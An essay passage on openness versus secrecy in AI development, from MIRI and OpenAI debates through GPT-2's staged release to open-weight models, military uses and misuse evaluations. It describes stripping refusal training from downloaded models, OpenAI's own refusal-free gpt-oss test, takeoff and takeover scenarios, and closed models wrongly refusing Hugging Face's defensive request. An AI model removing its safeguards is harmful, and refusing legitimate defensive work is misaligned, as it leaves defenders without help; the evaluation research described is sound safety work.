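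Withholding analysis makes it harder for people to decide what to do about the acceleration of AI research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its own successors), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. The public therefore has METR's conclusion on one of the most important questions without the reasons for it.

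Outsiders also have reason to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic admits that it also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The flu researchers had wanted to publish, and a board with no stake in their careers urged restraint. But Anthropic's business interest and its safety argument both favour secrecy, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

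Bostrom and colleagues also describe a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can block something that would benefit everybody. If a company alone holds the evidence about its own speed, its managers can keep that evidence from everyone else through an honest misjudgement. Anthropic did let METR publish its overall estimate, from which governments can learn how urgent the problem is without learning how to go faster. It has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A second independent group with access to the full evidence could check METR's reading of it without publishing the details that would help others go faster. For this to work, the company and the reviewers would have to agree on the terms of access before the next dispute, which American officials had not done in 2012.

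## Open-source AI, from the early proposals to OpenAI's GPT-2

In 2001, the Singularity Institute had to explain why it kept its work closed. It did not yet have a working program, whereas Anthropic had a lead over its rivals to protect in 2026. That July, a member of the Extropians list who signed as Reason asked why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers wrote software together in public. Many programmers there were interested in AI, and Reason asked whether letting ten or twenty of them help part-time could damage the institute's mission.

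### Practical objections in 2001

Yudkowsky replied on 12 July that he had once planned to make the AI open source, which means publishing the code for anyone to use and change. He had dropped the plan after reading Eric S. Raymond, a programmer who wrote about how such projects work. Open source suits a project that people already understand, as with Linux, which followed earlier versions of Unix. Volunteers are also hard to attract without running code that does something impressive, and a general AI might need an enormous amount of programming before it did anything. Volunteers coordinate loosely, while the early work on an AI would probably need a very close team. He was still willing to share tools that other people could use.

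Reason answered that the close team only had to design a framework, and outsiders could then write components to fit it. In Reason's experience, at least 80 per cent of programming time went on finishing things somebody had already specified. Adrian Tymes had gone further in April, urging Yudkowsky to publish notes detailed enough for someone else to build the system. Tymes had learned from his abandoned projects that people who keep a design in their heads can fool themselves about how complete it is.

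Nobody in this exchange mentioned terrorists, although Reason's question about damage was an opportunity to do so. Yudkowsky did care about security, and two months later he advised Spike Jones not to post an idea that terrorists might use. But he believed that anyone brilliant enough to build an AI on the computers of 2001 would probably know how to make it safe, so a hostile reader would have seemed an unlikely threat.

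### EURISKO and MIRI's closed research

By 2009 Yudkowsky did have a security reason for keeping code private. In the early 1980s the American researcher Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that discovered new rules of thumb and reportedly became champion at a wargame, but he never released the code. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer in Russia suggested that readers of the discussion site LessWrong write an open-source version, because nobody seemed to have reproduced Lenat's results and they might be an illusion.

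Yudkowsky replied that he was "glad the source code isn't published". He said a safe self-improving AI would need a precise theory of how it changed itself, whereas EURISKO combined whatever worked. He did not think EURISKO was powerful enough to be dangerous, but he thought anything even slightly more impressive than earlier self-modifying programs had a noticeable chance of ending in disaster.

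One reader called this "Security By Obscurity" and later argued that well-meaning researchers should know as much as malicious ones, so they could build countermeasures. Another thought the fear of AI was the real danger, because it might discourage people from making software humanity needed to survive. The Russian programmer then spent half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers and still couldn't work out the program's main loop. A published description can evidently leave readers with most of the work of rebuilding a program, so withholding code is more effective than it sounds. Whether this program's code was released probably mattered little, because the strongest later AI came from training large networks on data.

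The Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, announced in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

MIRI was looking for a theory of how to align advanced AI with human aims, and it could not tell in advance whether a successful theory would also help people build more powerful AI. The theory would be safe to publish if it resembled interval arithmetic, which keeps track of errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds but doesn't make computers any faster. But it might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of methods that can.

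The policy had other purposes. Some researchers had been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI also wanted to spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts. It compared its notes to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were much less useful to other people than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later produced. It admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

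Yudkowsky and MIRI worried mainly that ordinary AI researchers might use published ideas to build something powerful without being able to control it. This fits Yudkowsky's view that well-funded academics were a greater danger than al-Qaeda's programmers. It also means secrecy has much greater drawbacks, because a policy meant to stop careless researchers has to keep ideas from nearly the whole profession, including the people most able to find mistakes in them.

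### Hibbard and Goertzel defend open development

Hibbard had already argued for the opposite policy in *Open Source AI*, a workshop paper from about 2008. He noted that people usually described the danger as AI against humanity, and thought it was also important to stop a small group from using AI to rule everyone else. Politicians act for voters and managers act for shareholders, and both can be tempted to serve themselves. The usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. Hibbard thought AI designers and the people who control their resources act for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, so he wanted the law to recognise that role and the public to be able to see the design.

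Hibbard also expected outsiders to find errors. Yudkowsky hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI would remain friendly as it changed itself. Hibbard thought this was impossible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. In his view, the next best protection was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof existed, other mathematicians would need to check it.

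This is a good argument about the kind of AI Hibbard and Yudkowsky had in mind, which programmers would design and other programmers could read. It is weaker for a language model, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of trained weights. Outsiders with a copy can test the model and study its internal activity, but they can't review it line by line as they would Linux.

Hibbard also had a political argument for openness. Governments would have to pass laws about AI, and he thought people would cooperate more readily if experts they trusted could examine the designs. He was puzzled that the Singularity Institute wanted strict constraints on AI when its leader had expressed contempt for politics. He asked who would enforce the constraints, unless the institute meant to build an AI that took control before governments could react. His own evidence that openness builds trust came from Vis5D,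 a 3D data visualization program he had made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it came true. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, and it is also limited because a visualization program would be of very little use to a cult.

Hibbard acknowledged that malicious or incompetent people might use an open design to build harmful AIs. He argued that "benign and competent people" had to outcompete them, and that the resulting good AIs should then stop the bad ones. As in his earlier plan for regulation, he expected democracies to win this contest and wanted a public movement to keep their governments honest.

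He accepted that secrecy had arguably helped with nuclear and biological weapons, but he rejected the comparison with AI. Those weapons can only kill and damage, so the elites who control them have good reasons not to use them, since they would destroy productive capacity and lose their legitimacy. A selfish elite with a superhuman AI would lose nothing by using it and would become more powerful. It could also use the AI to stop anyone else from building one, which is much harder to do with a bomb.

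The comparison shows why a government or company might be more dangerous with secret AI than with secret weapons, but it is much less reassuring about hostile groups. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world and would not have cared about productive capacity. And if the first superhuman AI can prevent all others, a hostile group that built it could shut out its opponents just as easily.

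Ben Goertzel, who had worried in 2000 about people misusing AI, came to defend open development too. He became the Singularity Institute's director of research in early 2007, and under his leadership the institute sponsored OpenCog, an open-source AI project. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) admitted that terrorists might use such a project's code to build something terribly destructive. But they observed that the many existing terrorist groups made little use of the large amount of public knowledge about dangerous technologies. They thought the reason was social, because people who join terrorist groups are rarely the ones who can turn the latest published science into a working system.

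Goertzel and Pitt saw no way to estimate how strong this effect was. An open-source general AI might itself weaken the effect by doing the engineering for people who lack the skill.

They also doubted that a closed project would be safer. An outside party might seize it, its leaders might become corrupt, or a member might defect to another group for power or money. They distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone, and thought a closed team would never get as much criticism as a public one. They called their preference for openness intuitive and didn't claim to have proved that openness was better.

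Some of their nine suggestions are hard to reconcile with open code. One is that an AI's early self-improvement should be fairly slow, with people closely involved. OpenCog's developers could follow that rule, but anyone who copied the program could ignore it. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted advanced AI to be developed soon, before more powerful infrastructure let people with little concern for ethics build it by brute force. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that building an AI takes less skill over time, although he drew very different conclusions about publishing code.

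### The reply under a hard takeoff

Hibbard's plan for benign developers to outcompete malicious ones requires time. He thought, as he had in 2003, that years or decades might pass between human-level AI and an explosive rise in intelligence, because a new mind would have to learn from experience. He also expected talking computers and household robots to start a serious political debate before AI reached human level.

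Without that interval, publishing a design gives an advantage to whoever is least careful. Suppose a careful team publishes a working design but needs six more months to make it safe. A careless rival who can get a copy running in two months will be four months ahead. In a slow takeoff, other people could deal with the rival's early version, but in a hard takeoff it might have determined the future before the careful team finished.

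The rival in this example is unlikely to be a cult. If the published design still needs training on the scale of Grok 4, a group with a hundred chips would need centuries to train it, while another large company might need months. Publishing code therefore mainly helps competitors who already have the hardware, whereas publishing trained weights would remove the need for that training hardware.

### OpenAI and Dr. Evil

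OpenAI began in December 2015 as a well-funded non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs, and adopted a position close to Hibbard's. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk and Altman said they wanted many AIs to exist instead of a few, and Altman promised that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Musk said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

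Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil" who used OpenAI's work. Musk said they had debated that question quite a bit. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain those who aren't, so it was more likely that many AIs would stop "the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI, far more powerful than anything else, that went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands.

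The blogger Scott Alexander objected a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He imagined people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from parts of a Ford Model T engine, but a slight mistake in building it blows up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week both halves of the planet are destroyed.

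Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. An evil person could control the first superintelligence only if the control problem had been solved, which he thought was more than anyone could reasonably expect. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so Dr. Good needs a head start, and publishing the research eliminates that lead.

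He then asked which future OpenAI was trying to prevent. If AI progressed slowly and remained easy to control, he thought openness made the most sense, but a monopoly would be tolerable. People had once feared a Microsoft monopoly, and Apple and Google had overtaken the company. If AI could overpower a government before anyone reacted and still obey its owner, Dr. Evil would become a serious threat, which was a reason not to give him the research. If AI became that powerful that quickly and obeyed nobody, publishing would help Dr. Amoral destroy everyone.

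Alexander was probably too relaxed about the slow case. He trusted the state to break up an AI monopoly without asking what would happen if the state held it, and a government with a monopoly on advanced AI could do far worse things than Microsoft did. But he was right that Altman's answer depends on defenders having time and on defence being possible. A majority of good people can't necessarily undo what one bad person does with a weapon that is easy to use and hard to defend against.

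So far, events have been closest to Alexander's slow scenario. Companies have released one capable model after another, their failures have been correctable, and several competitors have stayed close to the leader. Under those conditions, OpenAI's founders had a stronger argument than Alexander allowed. But this record is poor evidence about what will happen if AI research speeds up as much as some developers now expect.

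### Bostrom's short and long term

Bostrom examined the question most thoroughly, in 2017. He judged that greater openness would be good in the short term, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people could use the latest methods. In the medium term, forcing companies to share everything might reduce their investment in research. But companies have other reasons to publish, such as attracting talented young researchers, who want their work to be seen. His best guess was that a laboratory that voluntarily became more open would speed up progress slightly, and that this would be beneficial overall.

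His long-term worry was the race to build the first superintelligent AI. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so the race will be closer. The leader then can't pause for six months to finish its safety work, or use a safety method that makes its AI a hundred times slower, without losing the lead. With more close competitors, it is also more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, just as the unilateralist's curse makes it more likely that somebody publishes.

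Bostrom also doubted that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check, as Altman hoped. Laboratories that share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and AIs able to restrain each other might not protect people. A world with many independent powers would also be vulnerable if some technology favoured attack over defence. His example was an engineered organism that is cheap to make and too expensive to defend against. Somebody would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war, or because they had "apocalyptic values".

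How much openness helps small groups depends on what is scarce. If computing power is the main obstacle, sharing algorithms helps rich companies and states most. But if hardware is plentiful and only one more idea is missing, openness gives a small group a much better chance of success. Suppose a group's chance under secrecy grows with the square of its size, because it must make every discovery itself. A group of ten then has one ten-thousandth of the chance of a group of a thousand. If all groups share their work and the chance grows only in proportion to size, the smaller group has one hundredth of the larger group's chance, a hundredfold improvement in its relative odds.

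Openness could still improve safety. Bostrom suspected that developers deceive themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works, because they get less objective feedback about safety. Outsiders might correct that bias. He therefore favoured openness about safety methods, goals and governance, provided it didn't reveal too much else. He thought a project might share its code and science early on, then stop when advanced AI was near. But if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't credibly commit it to sharing the benefits.

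In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write a coherent page or more, but it took a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

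OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and his co-authors called this an experiment. They acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to discuss the consequences. They also said the underlying methods were so central to AI research that controlling them would slow down the whole field.

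The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in language processing had reacted largely negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results, which was also the complaint about EURISKO. EFF, an American digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better. It warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks.

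OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. In the end, OpenAI released all four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Largest model released (parameters) | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI describes the full model but withholds it |
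| May | 355 million | OpenAI publishes sample texts from all four sizes and begins sharing the larger models with partners |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have told OpenAI that they have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Other developers have already released larger models |

The replications of GPT-2 show that one laboratory can only briefly hold back a model that others know how to build. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes two replications by students. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Several organisations, including the company Hugging Face and the makers of Grover, also copied OpenAI's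 caution. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, although several organisations could train one. The delay worked for about half a year, mainly because other people chose to cooperate.

OpenAI used the time for research on the risks. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had people read some of GPT-2's better articles, which a person had picked out. In one group, 72 per cent found the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. In a later survey that rated credibility out of ten, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cites the small size of the last increase as a reason for releasing the full model.

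This is an early use of the concept of marginal risk, and it shows how small increases in risk can accumulate. The last step looked small because OpenAI had already taken a larger one in August.

OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95 per cent of the largest GPT-2 model's texts but didn't consider it good enough to use alone. Detection is harder than that figure suggests when few posts are machine-written. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human ones. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 genuine ones, so only about one flagged post in six would be machine-written. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, while acknowledging that it could also help people avoid detection.

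### The Middlebury study and the misuse that followed

The study most relevant to fears about hostile groups came from the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, whose centre on terrorism was one of OpenAI's four research partners. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. The researchers' automated detectors had low accuracy but could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was generating text by machine.

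The result shows that a hostile group could adapt a released model to produce propaganda for its doctrine without building a model itself, but not that the propaganda would win recruits, which is harder. A movement that has enough writing to train on already has people who can write, so it would mostly gain the ability to produce more propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke similarly found in 2026 that AI only moderately increases the severity of likely threats such as propaganda.

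To see whether anyone was misusing GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues grouped potential misusers by skill. People with few skills, including some with ideological motives, discussed misusing the model but showed little understanding of how it worked. More capable programmers had built interfaces that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, but the researchers saw minimal immediate risk of a complete malicious product. States and other well-resourced groups were the most likely to have the means and motivation to misuse the model, but OpenAI could hardly observe them. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

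By November OpenAI had found people discussing spam and phishing but no sign that anyone had written the code to carry them out. The talk had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the original announcement had prompted much of it. If so, OpenAI's warning was itself an attention hazard, although it seems to have attracted people who could do little with the idea.

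These findings are decent evidence that unskilled extremists did not rush to use GPT-2, but they don't show that the staged release prevented any harm. The model needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing messages, so extremists might have found it just as little use if OpenAI had published everything in February. A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights afterwards, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

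After releasing GPT-2's weights, OpenAI withheld those of GPT-3 and offered the model through a hosted service in 2020. McGuffie and Newhouse, who had worked on the Middlebury study of GPT-2, tested how useful GPT-3 would be to extremists and also considered what extremists might do with "hypothetical unregulated models". The hosted service let OpenAI see how people used the model. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but its *Language model safety and misuse* reports that real cases of misuse included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, which had been less prominent in its early assessments.

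### OpenAI's practice by 2026

OpenAI has since become much more closed than its founders promised. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, although Altman had argued in 2015 that being a non-profit would let it put humanity before shareholders. When it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size or training methods. In 2026 it still offers its leading models only as a service, and in December it withheld the methods behind its cryptographic findings altogether. It did publish the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

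The charter correctly predicted that OpenAI would publish less, but it gave only safety and security as reasons. OpenAI now also withholds the same information for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a given secret keeps a dangerous capability from hostile groups or only protects a product from competitors. Bostrom was right to warn that openness could be reversed. OpenAI could stop sharing its best models when they became valuable, and the people who had relied on its promise couldn't enforce it.

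## Open-weight models: military use, misuse tests and safeguards

OpenAI can't take back gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025. Anyone who downloaded them can still copy, alter and run them without OpenAI's knowledge. Other developers, most of them Chinese, have since published the weights of much stronger models.

### Why a release is permanent

Withdrawing an open-weight model does little to stop its circulation, as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually took it down, but it was still circulating widely in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

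A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once. If it has released the weights, it can only publish a better version and hope people switch, and anyone who found the fault useful will keep the old one. After releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new flaws in it. That was a good way to improve the next model, but it could not fix copies people had already downloaded.

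Developers also attach licences to their weights, mostly to protect their business. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese summary of work by the analyst firm RedMonk, notes that Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. Lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers model weights. A company with customers and money to lose has good reason to respect a licence anyway, but a cult planning a massacre does not, and no court can make a foreign army comply.

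The other restraint is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals put off casual users, and a developer who leaves out this training makes misuse easier for everyone. But people with modest technical skill can remove such safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so refusals are least effective against determined users, the people they are most needed to stop.

Hardware limits are harder to get around. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Most people who download the model can't run it. They can use a smaller model, but it will be less capable. On one index, the best open model scored about 63, the best that fitted on a single server scored 52.6, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 40. A rich cult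 like Aum Shinrikyo could probably have bought the 64-chip set-up, but a few friends with a gaming computer could not. However, chips get cheaper and small models get better every year.

### ChatBIT and other military uses

In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's family of open models. They came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. Their paper, published that June, described a tool for collecting and processing intelligence and for answering questions relevant to operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command.

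ChatBIT was a modest system even for its time. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wrote that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not say how they had measured performance or whether any unit was using ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of words and word fragments in a normal training run.

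The researchers used Llama because Meta had already trained it on trillions of tokens, so they only had to add the military data. Pineau's comparison overlooks this. Small data sets can change a model considerably, as the experiments on ideological tuning showed. Still, 100,000 exchanges would mostly teach a weak model the vocabulary and manner of a staff officer, and would not make it good at analysing intelligence.

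Meta's terms forbade using Llama for military purposes, warfare or espionage. The company replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. The use was unauthorised, but Meta had no means of making the researchers stop. Its second argument was fair in the case of ChatBIT, because a country with China's laboratories would soon have had a military chatbot without Meta.

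A few days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and Scale AI introduced a version called Defense Llama. Until then, Meta's ban on military use had restrained the American military, which was willing to obey it, but not the Chinese military.

The Chinese army soon had better domestic models to choose from. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could drive itself on combat support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Tenders and press releases are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has, and outsiders cannot check the quality of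 the university's assessments.

American contractors have wanted open models for much the same reasons. WIRED reported in November 2025 that some were trying out gpt-oss for military use because it can run on computers with no internet connection. A foreign supplier cannot switch off such a model, and the company that trained it cannot see what users ask it.

These cases involve states with large armies and their own AI industries, so open weights saved them some time but gave them little they couldn't have built. The weights would help a small state or an armed movement with a few competent engineers and no laboratory much more. There is still little reporting of such groups using open models for anything beyond propaganda, translation and tinkering with drones, and ChatBIT is poor evidence of whether they do.

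### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss test

Meta's second argument was about marginal risk. If a group's chance of carrying out some attack in a given year is *p*<sub>0</sub> without the new model and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it, and the attack would do harm *H*, the marginal risk is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *H*.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. An analyst identifies a specific threat, assesses how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and then asks how much risk the open model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. The comparison matters because showing that a chatbot will explain something dangerous is weak evidence of added risk if a library book explains it too. They found that much of the earlier research on misuse had skipped some of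 the steps in this procedure.

The method's weakness is that every release raises *p*<sub>0</sub> for the next one. Suppose a group has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of carrying out an attack that would kill a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year. A new model that raises that chance by a fifth adds 20 deaths a year. If ten models in a row each raise it by a fifth, the average rises to about 619, even though no single release looked like a dramatic change from the one before. The small steps between versions of GPT-2 had the same problem, though harmlessly. Measuring each model against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the total increase.

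OpenAI made the most thorough attempt at such a test before it released gpt-oss, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025). The researchers reasoned that testing the model as published would be pointless because a hostile user would modify it first, so they modified it themselves. They produced versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests. They trained these to be as capable as possible, one in biology with access to a web browser and another at hacking exercises.

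OpenAI then compared these misused versions of gpt-oss with its own o3, a closed model whose weights only the company had, and with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. They did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which it requires extra safeguards, in both fields. Compared with the other open models, gpt-oss may have added slightly to what was possible in biology, but on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to it. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the weights.

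The comparison with other open models was strict, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss the extra training but mostly tested its rivals without it. The results therefore probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. Few companies have tried this hard to find dangerous capabilities in their own models. DeepSeek published no safety testing with its V3.2 model that December, as Transformer pointed out, and may have done none.

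There are reasons to be cautious about this result, though. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and it had an interest in launching the model. It asked outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, to review the method, but adopted only some of their recommendations. The test covered only two kinds of harm. It was also done on a computer, and such a test can show that a model answers hard biology questions but not what a person could do with the answers. In the laboratory trial with novices, the gap between the two was large.

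The result also went out of date quickly. OpenAI had started to treat its strongest hosted system as "High" in biology a few weeks before gpt-oss came out. @IT reports RedMonk's view that open models reached the practical usefulness of November 2025's closed models between April and July 2026. General usefulness is not the same as skill in biology, but it would be surprising if the best open models were still below a threshold that closed ones had crossed by the summer of 2025. If a developer repeated the test today and found no marginal risk, the reason might be that competitors had already released open models with similar capabilities.

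### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A safeguard would be much harder to remove if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1 per cent.

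The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects but scored close to chance on questions about biological threats. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training them on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with protection added after the main training.

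The filtered models had an important weakness because they could still use the missing information if a user supplied it, for example through a search tool. Since filtering hides facts but leaves the ability to reason about them, someone who already has the right papers gets more from a filtered model than someone who needs it to recall their contents. The models were also tiny by current standards, and one several hundred times as large might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

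Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The data had entered two later stages of training, mid-training (when developers feed a model more selected text) and reinforcement learning, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

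Moonshot also trained a comparable version without these precautions. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent and the released version scored 81.0 per cent. The Next Web reports a score of 33 per cent for the model's predecessor.

Filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but the released model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. The unfiltered version gained 57.5 points on that predecessor, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, since the released model fails twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. But an attacker can usually try again. If attempts were independent, the released model's 81 per cent success rate would rise to about 96 per cent with two attempts. The actual gain is smaller because the model will fail some tasks however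 often it tries.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subject removed | Biological threats | Hacking |
| Size of model | 6.9 billion parameters | About 3 trillion |
| Stage filtered | From the start of training | Later stages |
| Ability afterwards | Close to guesswork | 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 unfiltered |
| Test of putting the knowledge back | Yes, with strong resistance | No result announced |

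The difference in subject probably explains most of the contrast. Knowledge about dangerous pathogens is fairly separate from other knowledge, and a model can be a good assistant for nearly everyone without it. Hacking mostly takes programming skill and patience. A model that can find and fix faults in a large program has nearly everything it needs to exploit them, so most of the danger remains if the developer preserves the model's coding skill. Moonshot also applied its filter only after the model had been trained on much of the internet.

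Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This promise is weaker than it sounds because the absolute frontier includes closed models, whose developers can watch for attacks and cut off the attacker. An open model can stay behind that frontier and still be the first to make a particular skill available to anyone without such monitoring. For a hostile group, the more relevant comparison is between the new open model and the best model it could already use unobserved.

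Moonshot's figures also come from its own test, but governments had independently tested the model's predecessor, Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, used 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open model at 24 per cent. The tests were different, so the similarity to Moonshot's 33 per cent is a coincidence. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

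UK AISI and CAISI also tested the model on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. The institutes concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not interfere at any point. K3.1 Pro is clearly stronger than this model, though it is not known by how much.

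### What defenders gain from open weights

Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, was under attack in 2026, it asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack and blocked it. According to @IT, Hugging Face then defended itself using GLM, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

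An incident like this is the best security argument for open weights. Defensive and offensive work look almost identical from outside, so a cautious company will refuse some of both. Moonshot also argues in The Indian Express that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems. A hospital may not be allowed to send its code or patient records to a company abroad, but it can run an open model in its own building.

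The incident is a weaker argument for releasing everything. Hugging Face is well known, so a closed developer could have verified its identity and given it a version with fewer restrictions. Such programmes can serve large organisations, but they work badly for a volunteer who maintains small, widely used software or a firm in a country the developer doesn't serve.

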